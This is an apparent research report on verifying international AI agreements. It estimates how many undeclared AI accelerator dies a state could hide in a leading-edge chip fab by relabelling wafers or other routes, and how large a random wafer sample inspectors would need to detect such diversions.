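# Hiding undeclared AI accelerators in a leading-edge chip fab: worked sample-size estimates

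## What would be hidden in a fab, and what would inspectors sample?

AI accelerators are computer chips designed for the arithmetic that trains and runs AI models. A large training project uses thousands of them linked together in a data centre. A small number of factories, called fabs (short for fabrication plants), make almost all of the advanced ones, so researchers who study how treaties could limit AI development are interested in fabs. If a state promised to limit how many accelerators it built, or to report every one, the fab would be the earliest point at which it could break that promise. No such treaty exists, but anyone drafting one would want to know how large a hidden production run inspectors could expect to catch, and how much work that would take. The answer depends a good deal on how a fab makes chips.

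### From blank wafer to accelerator

A fab makes chips on wafers, thin polished discs of silicon that measure 300 mm across in leading-edge plants. Each blank wafer that enters production counts as one wafer start, and a fab's capacity is the number of wafer starts it can handle in a month. Machines build circuits on the wafer layer by layer. One machine coats the wafer with a light-sensitive film, a lithography machine projects a pattern onto the film through a mask, and other machines remove or add material according to the pattern. The fab repeats this cycle dozens of times over a period of months. Because the pattern comes from the masks, the same machines can make phone processors on one wafer and accelerators on another.

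The finished wafer carries a grid of rectangles called dies, each a separate circuit. A lithography machine can print an area of at most about 26 by 33 mm in a single exposure. Engineers call this maximum the reticle limit (a reticle is a mask). Phone processors are much smaller, and several hundred of them fit on a wafer. The largest accelerator dies come close to the limit, so a wafer holds only about sixty. A violator would want these large AI dies, and hidden output is best measured by the number of them.

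Wafers usually move through a fab in carriers, which typically hold 25, and the wafers that share a carrier are called a lot. Production software tracks each lot from machine to machine and records its intended product and the steps it has completed. An inspector who asked what the fab was making this month would receive a list drawn from records like these, and sampling would start from that list.

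At the end of the line, a tester probes every die to find out which ones work. Large dies often have a fault, but manufacturers can switch off the faulty part and sell the rest, so many of the usable dies on a wafer are imperfect. A saw then cuts the wafer into separate dies (dicing), and a packaging plant mounts the usable ones. The accelerator package, which is what a customer buys, holds one or more accelerator dies alongside stacks of high-bandwidth memory, a fast kind of memory that other factories supply. Because the memory is added only during packaging, dies still on the wafer lack one of the clearest signs of an AI chip.

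### Why a treaty would count chips at the fab

*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) describes a scheme in which accelerators occasionally log a snapshot of the model they are training, and inspectors later visit a random sample of an owner's chips to read the logs. With enough visits, inspectors should find at least one chip from any large forbidden training run. But they can sample only the chips they know about, so an owner could train on a second, undeclared stock and pass every inspection.

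Shavit proposed a directory of who owns each chip, starting at the fab. Inspectors would monitor the production lines to learn how many chips the world makes. Wafers would then go to dicing and packaging under a chain of custody, and the last holder would be responsible for any that went missing. Once a finished chip reached its buyer, the directory would link the chip's unique identifier to the buyer's name. Shavit thought the worldwide count might be "relatively straightforward" because in 2023 fewer than two dozen plants could make chips at the 14-nanometre generation or finer. Dicing and packaging plants are less concentrated, which is a reason to complete the count before wafers leave the fab.

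Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, preferred that a treaty body track chips from manufacture onwards rather than search for secret data centres. The world has tens of thousands of data centres, few of which are likely to house AI chips. Better methods of distributed training may also let several modest sites work together as one large one, and a diverted accelerator looks much like any other computer from a distance. Scher and Thiergart assume that a state might spend billions of dollars on evasion, so they do not want verification to depend on finding the right building.

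In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) put the idea into treaty language. Their draft would halt progress towards AI systems far more capable than humans. Under Article VI, which covers chip production, a technical body would monitor new AI chips from fabrication until their installation in declared facilities. The monitoring would cover memory, logic dies, testing, packaging and assembly. Where monitoring proved infeasible, production would stop until the technical body was satisfied. An executive council, at first just the United States and China, could also cap the number of AI chips made in a year.

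Under the draft, even a small amount of hidden production would matter. Any group of linked chips above 16 H100-equivalents would have to be in a monitored facility. The draft defines an H100-equivalent as the computing speed of one Nvidia H100 accelerator, or 989 trillion operations a second in 16-bit arithmetic. If a wafer yields 50 usable dies and each, once packaged, matches an H100, one wafer is enough for about three times the limit (50 divided by 16). One wafer would not be enough to train a frontier model, but an error of a few hundred wafers in the count would represent enough computing power to concern the drafters.

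### Three ways to hide output

An operator of a declared fab, which inspectors may enter, has three ways to get accelerators that appear in no directory.

The easiest method to picture is relabelling, in which the fab makes accelerator wafers but records them as another product, such as phone processors or networking chips. Every wafer is on the list, the totals add up, and only the product name is false.

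The operator can also leave some wafers off every list that inspectors see, from the time they enter the line as blanks until they leave it. The product names on the lists are then all correct, but the total number of wafers is too low.

In false scrap, the fab declares its accelerator wafers correctly but reports some of the good dies as faulty. It claims to have destroyed them and secretly sends them to a packaging plant. Large dies often fail, so a somewhat higher failure rate may not look suspicious.

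Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, gives a longer list of evasions, with measures against each. One of them, under-reported production at a declared fab, covers both relabelling and unlisted wafers. Against it he proposes instruments on the chip-making machines, checks on the fab's purchases of materials, and continuous monitoring of everything that leaves the site. These measures work well against unlisted wafers, because an unrecorded wafer still takes up machine time and still has to leave the site. They do less against relabelling. A fab that calls accelerators phone processors buys and ships as many wafers as it reports, so wafer counts will match its records. To detect relabelling, the instruments would have to record which masks the machines load, or someone would have to look at the wafers.

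Baker also considers an operator who falsely reports that old chips have been melted down, which is similar to the false-scrap problem at a fab. He suggests having both inspectors and unattended cameras at the destruction. The MIRI draft's article on consolidating existing stocks has a related rule that counts a broken or defective AI chip as working until the technical body has certified its destruction. A similar rule could apply to rejected dies.

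The remaining possibilities are undeclared machines inside a declared fab and entirely undeclared fabs. Baker would look for the machines by inspecting the building against its declared layout, and for the fabs through satellites, intelligence and equipment suppliers' sales records. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) argues that a covert fab could not produce frontier AI chips today because such a plant is too large and complex to build unseen. If that is right, a violator's best option for the next few years is to make undeclared chips in a known fab.

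Inspectors can detect relabelling by drawing wafers at random and checking what they are. This method cannot find a wafer that is missing from the list, because inspectors can only draw wafers that are listed. It also doesn't detect false scrap, because the wafer is listed as an accelerator wafer and testing confirms that it is one. How much a violator could gain by these other two routes is a separate and serious problem.

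### What a random sample can find

Suppose a fab lists 1,000 wafers as phone processors, but 10 of them carry accelerators. These 10 are the diverted wafers, and all 1,000 are the listed population. Inspectors draw 100 wafers at random from the list and test each one to see what is on it. The sampling fraction, the share of the list they test, is 10%.

On average such a sample contains one diverted wafer, but inspectors have only about a 65% chance of finding at least one. Each diverted wafer has a 90% chance of staying out of the sample, and the violator escapes only if all ten stay out. The chance of that is roughly 0.9^10, or about 35%. An exact count, which allows for the fact that inspectors draw each wafer only once, gives 34.7%. The chance of finding at least one diverted wafer is called the detection probability, and the chance of missing them all is usually written β.

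By the same arithmetic, testing 200 wafers instead of 100 raises the detection probability to about 89%. If the violator had diverted one wafer rather than ten, 100 tests would have only a 10% chance of catching it. Sampling therefore detects large diversions more reliably than small ones, so inspectors need to decide how many hidden accelerators would be too many before they can choose how many wafers to test.

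Inspectors need to find only one hidden wafer. A single wafer of accelerators recorded as phone processors proves the fab's records false and allows a much fuller search. Shavit applies the same reasoning to data centres, where inspectors need to catch only one chip from each large training run.

The 65% rests on three conditions. The operator must commit to the list before learning which wafers the inspectors will draw, or it will move or rename the diverted ones in time to avoid detection. The draw must be random. And the test must detect every accelerator wafer in the sample, which depends on what the inspectors can see and how far through production the wafer is.

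### What the published proposals say about inspecting a fab

Fab inspection is proposed fairly often in this literature but seldom worked out in detail. Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals for international AI agreements and found that six include some form of production tracking and three include fab inspections. They regard tracking from fabrication onwards, together with controls on chip transfers and on fabs, as technically sufficient for now to keep new chips inside a monitored system, partly because so few plants are involved that production could be halted as a last resort. That judgement assumes that each accelerator enters the tracking system at the fab as an accelerator, which a relabelled wafer does not.

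In *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024) suggest that inspectors could use a fab's floor area or its number of lithography machines to put an upper bound on how many chips it can make. This check takes little effort, is hard to fake, and would expose a fab whose claimed output was far below what its machines could deliver. However, it would not show what share of those chips are accelerators. The paper also suggests that inspectors examine "a sample of chips, potentially midway through production", to confirm that the chips contain whatever control mechanisms a treaty requires. To find relabelled wafers, inspectors would instead have to sample mainly from products declared as unrelated to AI. The paper does not give a sample size.

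Scher and Thiergart list physical inspection and continuous monitoring of fabs among their mechanisms. Inspectors would use cameras, employee interviews and inventory audits to check that a plant has the capacity it claims and is not engaged in unauthorised production or distribution. Wafer sampling would fit naturally into an inventory audit, but their entry on fab inspection gives no sample size.

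Article VI of the MIRI draft leaves its monitoring methods to an annex that nobody has written yet. The most important question for sampling is how to tell an AI chip from another chip, and the notes to the article contain two different views on this. In one place, Scher and colleagues warn that it is difficult to discern a chip's function from its outward characteristics. In another, they say that AI chips are "easily differentiated" from the smartphone chips that share some of the same production processes, because AI chips have large high-bandwidth memory and specialised circuits for matrix multiplication. Both remarks can be true at different stages of production. A finished accelerator package with its memory attached is hard to mistake. A wafer has no such memory yet, so an inspector has to go by the size, layout and circuits of the dies.

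For chips that have already left the factory, Shavit calculated the number that inspectors would have to examine each year for a 90% chance of catching a forbidden training run within 30 days of its end. For an owner of 100,000 chips and a run the size of Google's 2022 language model PaLM, the figure is about 3,000. His worldwide estimate is roughly 232,000 chips a year, assuming ten million chips, each three times as fast as an H100, and a run of about 10<sup>25</sup> operations. If each inspector examined 1,000 chips a year, this would take about 232 inspectors, fewer than the 280 that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear facilities, had in 2021.

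Baker's estimate assumes a far larger stock of 2.5 billion chips, a deliberately pessimistic figure. If a serious violation needs between 10,000 and 100,000 chips, a 90% chance of detecting it takes 580,000 examinations a year at the low end of that range and 58,000 at the high end. For comparison, he estimates that IAEA inspectors examine about 140,000 items in their yearly inventories.

Sampling may well be practical for chips in data centres, as these figures suggest, but the figures do not carry over to a fab. A wafer holds dozens of accelerator dies, so a violator can hide the same number of accelerators in far fewer objects, and a sample is less likely to include one. Shavit and Baker sample known AI chips to check that each is where it should be, has not been tampered with, and carries no traces of a forbidden run, whereas in a fab the suspicious wafers sit among products that nobody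 would otherwise have examined. Inspectors also have less time, because a wafer leaves the fab within months, while a chip stays in a data centre for years and can be inspected again. Baker warns that his cost estimates assume inspectors can verify a fab's output without interrupting production, and that the costs "could be much higher" if they cannot.

### The base case

Calculating a sample size requires assumptions about the fab, so the example below uses a hypothetical fab with round numbers.

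| Quantity | Assumed value |
|---|---|
| Wafer starts | 100,000 a month |
| Wafers in a lot | 25 |
| Accelerator dies on a wafer | about 63, each close to the reticle limit |
| Usable accelerator dies on a wafer | 50 |
| How the fab records diverted wafers | as some other product |

Under these assumptions, inspectors would face 4,000 new lots every month, and each diverted wafer would give the violator 50 accelerator dies. It is debatable how closely the capacity and die figures match those of real fabs, and readers with better numbers for a particular plant can substitute them.

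The last row of the table assumes that inspectors have a complete list of wafers, on which every diverted wafer appears under a false name. This is the situation in which a random sample has a fair chance of working, so a violator who knew that inspectors would sample wafers would have good reason to choose one of the other two routes.

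## How many wafers does a leading-edge fab start, and how many accelerators does each one give?

The base-case fab starts 100,000 wafers a month, and each diverted wafer gives a violator 50 usable accelerator dies. Both are round numbers, but the die figure is much better supported. Chip makers rarely publish the capacity of a single plant, so the public figures for wafers come mostly from newspapers in Taiwan and from market analysts. For dies, the size of at least one widely used accelerator die is public, and much of the rest can be calculated from geometry.

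### Phases, sites and process nodes

The obvious model for a large fab is TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes chips for Nvidia, Apple, AMD and many other designers. Epoch AI, a research organisation that estimates global AI chip production, assumes that TSMC has about 90% of the world's capacity for chips at 5 nm and below.

TSMC's capacity comes in units of several sizes, and people call more than one of them a "fab". The smallest is the phase, which the company builds and equips as one project. Global Semi Research's *Decoding TSMC's Advanced Process Roadmap* (2026), which draws on an expert interview from the research firm Third Bridge, puts a standard phase at 25,000 wafers a month. Several phases on one campus form a site, such as Fab 18 in southern Taiwan. A process node is a generation of manufacturing technology, such as 3 nm, though the number no longer measures any part of the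 circuit. A company can run one node at several sites.

The base-case fab is therefore the size of four phases. For comparison, Tom's Hardware's *Analyzing TSMC's fab expansion roadmap* puts Intel's most advanced plant, Fab 52, at around 40,000 wafer starts a month when fully running.

A large TSMC site is bigger than the base case. TSMC puts the combined 2025 capacity of its six largest sites at more than 13 million wafers, or about 180,000 a month per site on average. For 2024, it listed four sites with a combined capacity of more than 12.74 million wafers, or about 265,000 a month each. The average probably fell because the newer list includes Fab 20 and Fab 22, which were only starting up. Neither average describes a leading-edge fab very well, because the six sites also make much older kinds of chip, some with features of 0.13 micrometres.

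Published accounts differ on how much of TSMC's Fab 18 makes 3 nm chips. Global Semi Research describes eight 3 nm phases, with a combined capacity of 200,000 wafers a month once all are running. Tom's Hardware counts four phases at 5 nm and four at 3 nm. At 25,000 wafers a month per phase, that count gives Fab 18 only 100,000 wafers a month at 3 nm, well short of what the press reports for the node. Part of the gap may be explained by TSMC's conversion of 5 nm lines to 3 nm; according to Tom's Hardware, 3 nm production reuses 85–90% of the 5 nm tools. A treaty could not assign each building a fixed capacity, because the same machines can move from one node to the next within a year.

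### TSMC's capacity at 3 nm and 2 nm

Most new AI accelerators moved to the 3 nm node in 2026. TechNode, a news site that covers Chinese technology, reported from supply-chain sources that TSMC had raised its 3 nm capacity to 160,000–175,000 wafers a month in the second quarter of that year. *TSMC 3nm Monthly Wafer Starts to Hit 180K by Early 4Q26* (2026), from the market-research firm TrendForce, relayed a lower figure from the Taiwanese newspaper *Economic Daily News*. The newspaper's unnamed sources said that starts were nearly 150,000 a month in the first half of 2026 and could reach 180,000 early in the fourth quarter. A month later, TrendForce's *TSMC’s 3nm Reportedly to Overtake 5nm as Top Revenue Node in 2H26* (2026) repeated both numbers, citing the investment firm Wedbush.

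| Estimate from | Period | 3 nm wafers a month |
|---|---|---|
| SemiAnalysis, cited by Epoch AI | last quarter of 2025 | about 128,000 shipped |
| Epoch AI, from TSMC's revenue | last quarter of 2025 | about 133,000 shipped |
| Third Bridge's expert, via Global Semi Research | end of 2025 | over 150,000 |
| *Economic Daily News*, via TrendForce | first half of 2026 | nearly 150,000 |
| Supply-chain sources, via TechNode | second quarter of 2026 | 160,000–175,000 |
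| *Economic Daily News* and Wedbush, via TrendForce | early fourth quarter of 2026 | 180,000 expected |
| Third Bridge's expert, via Global Semi Research | end of 2026 | 180,000–200,000 expected, possibly 220,000 |

Epoch AI's estimate is the easiest to check because it starts from TSMC's published revenue, which included $8.01 billion from 3 nm wafers in the last quarter of 2025. Epoch AI divides that by an assumed price of $20,000 a wafer to get 400,000 wafers, or about 133,000 a month. The main weakness is the price, which Epoch AI puts between $17,000 and $22,000. That range gives 121,000 to 157,000 wafers a month. SemiAnalysis, a firm that models the chip industry, put shipments in that quarter at 385,000 wafers, 4% below Epoch AI's central estimate.

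The revenue estimates are lower than the press figures, but Epoch AI counts finished wafers that TSMC has shipped, whereas the newspapers report starts or capacity. Wafers ship months after they are started, so when a node is growing fast, monthly shipments are lower than monthly starts. Epoch AI estimates that 3 nm shipments rose from 244,000 wafers in the first quarter of 2025 to 400,000 in the fourth. The fourth-quarter figure averages 133,000 wafers a month, which is consistent with 150,000 starts a month by the end of that quarter.

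It would not be right to treat the press reports as several independent measurements, however.

 

Wedbush and *Economic Daily News* may agree only because they got the number from the same source. TechNode's August report, *TSMC's 2nm monthly capacity to reach 100,000 wafers* (2026), also draws on *Economic Daily News*. TSMC's revenue is the only input here that does not come from unnamed sources or an analyst's model.

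Estimates for mid-2026 range from just under 150,000 to 175,000 wafers a month. The gap of about 25,000 wafers is equal to a whole phase of the fab and, on the base-case assumptions, would yield 1.25 million usable accelerator dies a month, far more than a violator would need to hide. Published capacity figures therefore can't be used to spot a diversion. Inspectors inside the fab could get a better estimate by counting machines, as Wasil and colleagues suggest, but if their upper bound for a fab starting 100,000 wafers a month were 10% too high, half a million dies a month could still go undeclared.

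The 2 nm node is newer and smaller. TSMC began mass production at the end of 2025. According to TechNode's *TSMC accelerates 2nm expansion as AI demand surges* (2026), the company said five 2 nm fabs would ramp up during 2026. Five full phases of 25,000 wafers a month each would start 125,000 a month between them, though new phases take about a year to fill. *Economic Daily News*, again cited by TrendForce, put starts at 50,000–60,000 a month in the first half of 2026 and expected nearly 100,000 by the end of the year.

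Tom's Hardware used another method to estimate about 90,000 wafers a month at the end of 2026. TSMC expects its first-year output at 2 nm to be 45% higher than at 3 nm, and earlier reports put 3 nm at around 60,000 wafers a month by the end of its first year. Increasing that rate by 45% gives 87,000. The method is rough because it applies a ratio of yearly output to the rate in a single month, but the result is close to the newspaper's figure.

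A fab with 100,000 wafer starts a month would be about the size of TSMC's entire 2 nm operation at the end of 2026, or a little over half the size of its 3 nm operation. That is large for one plant but realistic for one site running one node.

### How much of the output is already for AI

A relabelled accelerator wafer has to pass as some other product, so it matters how many wafers of other products the fab makes. At 3 nm, their share is shrinking quickly. The SemiAnalysis article *The Great AI Silicon Shortage* (Chiam, Xie and Wang, 2026) estimates that AI takes just under 60% of TSMC's 3 nm output in 2026 and will take 86% in 2027. Until recently, phone and PC processors filled most of the node.

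The AI category in the SemiAnalysis model covers accelerators, the ordinary processors that sit beside them in a server, and the networking chips that connect them. The Decoder's *AI chips are pushing everything else off TSMC's most advanced production lines* reported the 2027 figure as the share going to AI accelerators alone, which overstates their share. The difference matters to inspectors because a fab could falsely declare an accelerator wafer as a wafer of data-centre networking chips, which the model also counts as AI demand.

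If TSMC starts 180,000 wafers a month late in 2026, a non-AI share of just over 40% would be about 72,000 wafers a month. Smartphones would account for about half of those, since Chiam and colleagues count 437,000 smartphone wafer starts at 3 nm over the whole year, or about 36,000 a month. Global Semi Research expects capacity of 250,000 wafers a month in 2027. With 86% of that going to AI, only about 35,000 a month would be left for everything else.

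In the base-case fab, the 2026 mix would leave roughly 40,000 non-AI wafers a month, and the 2027 mix would leave 14,000. With fewer phone wafers to check, inspectors can test a larger share of them, which makes it harder for a violator to pass off accelerators as phone processors. This depends on demand forecasts, though, and Chiam and colleagues also note that phone makers are moving to 2 nm. Violators may then be able to hide accelerators among 2 nm phone wafers instead.

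The older 5 nm node also needs watching. TSMC makes Nvidia's H100 and its successor, Blackwell, on refined versions of that process, and Chiam and colleagues expect Blackwell to outsell Nvidia's newer 3 nm generation, Rubin, throughout 2026. Epoch AI's revenue method gives 576,000 wafers for the 5 nm family in the last quarter of 2025, or 192,000 a month, which is more than for 3 nm. Epoch AI estimates that the four largest American designers of AI accelerators used only about 10% of TSMC's output across both nodes in 2025. Even if all of those wafers had been 5 nm, they would have been only about 16% of that node's output. A violator willing to use slightly older accelerators could therefore have hidden their wafers among a very large number of ordinary ones.

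### Unfinished wafers

A wafer's cycle time is the time it takes to go from blank disc to finished circuits. If a fab starts wafers at a steady rate, the number of unfinished wafers in it at any moment is that rate multiplied by the cycle time.

Three months is a reasonable working assumption for the cycle time of a leading-edge process. Tom's Hardware puts the number of processing steps at about 5,000. To finish them in 90 days, a wafer would have to complete a step every 26 minutes on average, day and night, including the time it spends waiting. Wafers wait because they travel in lots, while some machines, such as those for lithography, process them one at a time.

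With 100,000 starts a month and a cycle time of three months, the base-case fab holds 300,000 unfinished wafers, in 12,000 lots. A cycle time of two months would mean 200,000 wafers, and four months would mean 400,000. The wafers range from nearly blank to nearly complete, and some will not yet carry enough of the pattern to show what they are.

The cycle time also limits how far apart visits can be. If the cycle takes three months and inspectors come every three months, every wafer is in the fab for at least one visit. If they come every six months, about half of the wafers enter and leave between visits, and an operator who knew the dates could start the diverted wafers the day after the inspectors left. Inspectors could still check the records for those wafers but could not examine the wafers themselves.

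Inspectors still have some chance of finding a wafer after it leaves the fab. Epoch AI assumes that accelerators are sold about ten weeks after their wafer is completed, with a range of 8 to 14 weeks. Testing and dicing take the first few weeks, and packaging takes most of the rest. With a three-month cycle in the fab before that, a violator would wait more than five months from the first step on a blank wafer to a working accelerator.

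Some wafers do not stay in one building. Chiam and colleagues expect TSMC to run its 3 nm lines at more than 100% of their nominal capacity in the second half of 2026, partly by sending wafers to other fabs for certain layers. TSMC also manages its large sites through a common control system that, according to Tom's Hardware, makes several fabs work as one. This complicates inspection, because the list of wafers for a single building would include some that are elsewhere on the day of the visit.

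### How many dies fit on a wafer

The best public example of a large accelerator die is the H100's. In its technical description of the chip, Nvidia gives the die area as 814 mm², which is 95% of the 858 mm² reticle limit.

A common formula estimates how many whole dies fit on a round wafer:

dies per wafer ≈ πd²/(4S) − πd/√(2S)

Here d is the wafer's diameter and S is the area of one die. The first term divides the wafer's area by S, as if no silicon went to waste. The second term subtracts the dies that the edge cuts through. It divides the wafer's circumference by √(2S), the diagonal of a square die.

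For a 300 mm wafer and the H100's 814 mm² die, the first term is 86.8 and the second is 23.4, which leaves 63 whole dies. For a die at the full reticle limit of 858 mm², the terms are 82.4 and 22.8, which leaves about 60. Larger dies lose a larger share of the wafer at its edge. The H100 die loses 27% of the first term, while a 100 mm² phone processor would lose 9%, leaving about 640 whole dies.

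The formula does not exclude the outermost ring of the wafer, which manufacturers cannot use. Epoch AI allows 3 mm for this ring. Reducing the diameter to 294 mm lowers the estimate to 60 dies per wafer for the H100 and 57 for the full-size die.

However, the formula slightly underestimates the count for dies this large. A circle 294 mm in diameter can hold 64 rectangles of 26 by 33 mm, in eight rows of 4, 8, 10, 10, 10, 10, 8 and 4. Any smaller die that fits in the same exposure gives at least as many. So the base case's 63 is about right for a die near the reticle limit, and is unlikely to be off by more than a few dies either way.

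### How many of the dies are usable

Defects are the larger uncertainty. A speck of dust or a flaw in one layer can ruin the circuit beneath it, and a big die offers a big target. Engineers measure the problem by defect density, written D0, which is the average number of harmful defects per square centimetre. If defects fall at random, the share of dies that have none at all is

flawless share = exp(−A·D0)

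where A is the area of the die in square centimetres. This is the Poisson formula, which gives the chance that a random event with a known average rate happens zero times. An H100 die covers 8.14 cm². At 0.1 defects per cm² it has 0.814 defects on average, and exp(−0.814) is 44%. Of 63 dies, about 28 would be flawless.

TSMC has disclosed defect densities for some earlier nodes. Cutress (2020), in *‘Better Yield on 5nm than 7nm’*, reported from company presentations that the 7 nm process had reached 0.09 defects per cm² three quarters after volume production began. The 5 nm process was at 0.10–0.11 in August 2020, and TSMC expected it to fall below 0.10 within months. The H100 is made on a process from the 5 nm family, so 0.1 is a sensible value for it, and perhaps a cautious one after several more years of improvement.

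For newer nodes, the public statements are only relative. According to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC discloses N2 defect density*, TSMC said in April 2025 that 2 nm had a lower defect density than 3 nm, 5 nm or 7 nm at the same point in development. The article also describes a chart on which the 2 nm curve starts above the 5 nm curve and then falls steeply, so the comparison seems to depend on the date chosen. A figure for one product may also not apply to another. WikiChip Fuse's *TSMC Talks 7nm, 5nm, Yield, And Next-Gen 5G And HPC Packaging* notes that TSMC began reporting 7 nm defect densities separately for mobile and high-performance chips.

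Many accelerator dies with flaws can still be sold, because a die consists largely of identical blocks and works with a few of them switched off. The full H100 die has 144 processor blocks. Nvidia enables 132 of them in its main version and 114 in a slower one that plugs into an ordinary server slot. It also enables only 10 of the 12 memory controllers and 50 of the 60 megabytes of cache. The computing vendor Spheron says dies that cannot run 132 blocks reliably can go into the slower version.

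With this many spares, a die rarely runs out. Nvidia groups the blocks in pairs, and the main version leaves six of the 72 pairs unused. Even if each defect disabled a whole pair, a die would need more than six defects to exceed its spares. At an average of 0.814 defects per die, that happens to about two dies in 100,000. Dies usually fail because of a single defect in a part that has no spare.

Replacing the area of the whole die in the Poisson formula with the area that has no spare gives a simple estimate of the usable share. For 50 of 63 dies to be usable at 0.1 defects per cm², the part without spares must be about 28% of the die. Nvidia does not give that percentage in its description of the chip. A figure of 28% seems plausible for a die with spare processors, cache and memory controllers, but a true value of 50% would not be very surprising.

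| Defects per cm² | Flawless dies out of 63 | Usable dies if 28% of the area has no spare | Usable dies if 50% has no spare |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 42 | 56 | 51 |
| 0.10 | 28 | 50 | 42 |
| 0.15 | 19 | 45 | 34 |
| 0.20 | 12 | 40 | 28 |

Real defects tend to cluster on the same dies, so the formula somewhat understates how many dies have none. But it also counts every defect-free die as good, even one that runs too slowly or uses too much power to sell. Epoch AI, which works with yields directly, uses 50–85% for advanced nodes, with large dies towards the bottom of that range. For 63 dies, that gives 32 to 54 usable ones.

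Most of these cases fall between 30 and 55 usable dies per wafer, and 50 is near the top of that range. A high figure is the cautious choice because it assumes a violator gets more chips from each wafer that inspectors miss. The violator then needs to divert fewer wafers to reach a given number of chips, which makes the diversion harder to detect. A violator might also keep dies that a commercial seller would reject, such as those with only 100 working blocks.

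### From dies to packages and H100-equivalents

An H100 package holds one accelerator die, so a wafer with 50 usable dies gives up to 50 packages. Many newer accelerators put two large dies in each package, so the same wafer gives up to 25. Others combine a larger number of small dies, which would change what an inspector should look for on the wafer.

Packaging loses a few more dies. Epoch AI puts the success rate at 95–99% for the mature version of TSMC's advanced packaging process, and somewhat lower for the version that Blackwell uses. Out of 25 two-die packages, one might fail, and both of its dies would be lost.

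A violator gets fewer packages from each wafer with the newer products, but each package is much faster. Wccftech, a hardware news site, lists 208 billion transistors for the B200, the first widely sold Blackwell accelerator, against 80 billion for the H100. If the B200 performs about 2,250 trillion 16-bit operations a second, the commonly quoted figure, then dividing by the 989 trillion that define one H100-equivalent gives 2.3 H100-equivalents per package, or a little over 1.1 per die.

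| Usable dies on a wafer | Two-die packages | H100-equivalents as H100s | H100-equivalents as B200s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 15 | 30 | 34 |
| 50 | 25 | 50 | 57 |
| 55 | 27 | 55 | 61 |

The table assumes that every H100 die is good enough for the main version. Nvidia's preliminary figures are 1,000 trillion operations a second for the main version and 800 trillion for the slower one, so a die that qualifies only for the slower version counts as about 0.8 H100-equivalents. If ten of the 50 dies were like this, the wafer would give 48 H100-equivalents.

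In 16-bit arithmetic, then, a B200 wafer provides only slightly more computing power than an H100 wafer. But AI companies increasingly use numbers of 8 bits or fewer, which newer chips process much faster. Even the H100 is twice as fast at 8 bits as at 16. A treaty that counted only 16-bit operations would therefore underestimate what a hidden wafer of recent accelerators could do.

The conversion is much less certain for the 3 nm generation. Chiam and colleagues calculate that moving a quarter of 2026's smartphone wafers to accelerators would allow about 700,000 more Rubin accelerators or 1.5 million more of Google's TPU v7. A quarter of those 437,000 wafers is about 109,000, which gives roughly 6 Rubins or 14 TPUs a wafer. Both are well below 25, and defects alone can't explain the gap for Rubin. Each Rubin package has two large dies, so 6 packages a wafer would mean that only about a fifth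 of the dies were usable, far below the bottom of Epoch AI's range. The calculation may include the other 3 nm chips that a Rubin system needs, such as server processors and network switches, but a violator could buy or make those separately.

If 6 packages per wafer were the correct figure for the accelerator dies alone, a violator would have to divert about four times as many wafers as the base case assumes to get the same number of packages. Sampling would then be more likely to detect the diversion, so the base case's figure of 25 is the more cautious assumption.

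Dies are also a fairly cheap part of an accelerator. At Epoch AI's median price of $18,500 for a wafer on the H100's process, 50 usable dies per wafer cost $370 each. That is about a tenth of the $3,480 that Epoch AI estimates for all the components of an H200, a version of the H100 with more memory. A thousand wafers would cost $18.5 million, a small sum for a state prepared to spend billions on evasion. To turn the dies into accelerators, a violator would also need advanced packaging and high-bandwidth memory, and the memory would be harder to get quietly. Epoch AI estimates that the four largest American designers used 97% of the world's supply of this memory in the last quarter of 2025, along with 84% of TSMC's advanced packaging capacity.

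## What share of its output would a violator have to divert?

A violator who wanted 10,000 accelerator dies from the base-case fab would have to divert 200 wafers, or 0.2% of one month's wafer starts. A million dies would require 20,000 wafers, or 20% of the month's starts. A small sample would almost certainly expose the larger diversion but would probably miss the smaller one. Inspectors therefore have to choose a goal quantity before they draw a sample. This is the number of undeclared accelerator dies they want to be confident of detecting. The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues does not set one for fabs, but nuclear inspectors have used a similar quantity since the 1970s.

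### The nuclear precedent

The IAEA plans its inspections around the "significant quantity", which its 2022 glossary defines as roughly the amount of nuclear material a state would need before inspectors could no longer rule out a bomb. The amount is 8 kg for plutonium and, for highly enriched uranium, 25 kg of uranium-235. Both figures allow for material lost in making a bomb. A goal for accelerators can make the same allowance by counting only usable dies.

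A detection goal needs a time period and a probability as well as a quantity. At each facility, IAEA inspectors try to rule out both abrupt diversion, in which a state takes a significant quantity all at once, and protracted diversion, in which it takes small amounts that add up to a significant quantity over an accounting period. The agency can also set a required detection probability for each state. A complete goal for a fab might therefore be a 90% chance of detecting the diversion of 10,000 dies over any twelve months.

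The IAEA has also estimated how long a state would need to turn each material into bomb parts, and it uses those estimates to help decide how often inspectors visit. Plutonium metal would take 7 to 10 days, and low-enriched uranium 3 to 12 months. Accelerator dies are closer to the uranium, because they also take months to put to use. Testing and packaging take about ten weeks, and installation then takes weeks or months. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) notes that the cloud company CoreWeave needed about three months for installation in early 2025, and only weeks by the end of that year. Training a large model takes weeks or months more. If inspectors discovered a diversion a month after the wafers left the fab, they would probably still have time to stop the training run.

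The comparison is weaker for setting a goal quantity. A bomb needs a minimum amount of material, but there is no comparable minimum number of accelerators, because half as many chips can often train the same model in about twice the time. Any goal quantity for a fab therefore depends on a judgement about how much computing power is dangerous.

### What each quantity could train

Four goals cover the plausible range: 1,000, 10,000, 100,000 and 1,000,000 dies. The simplest assumption is that each die becomes one H100, which can do 989 trillion 16-bit operations a second. Chips in a real training run spend much of their time waiting for data and for each other, so suppose that they achieve 40% of this speed. In a year of about 31.6 million seconds, 10,000 of them would perform

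10,000 × (989 × 10<sup>12</sup>) × 0.4 × (3.16 × 10<sup>7</sup>) ≈ 1.2 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations.

That is about 25 times as much computing as went into gpt-oss-120B, which OpenAI released openly in 2025. Scher and colleagues estimate that gpt-oss-120B took about 5 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations and that DeepSeek-R1, a leading Chinese model from the same year, took about 4 × 10<sup>24</sup>. With 10,000 hidden H100s, a violator could repeat either run in about two weeks.

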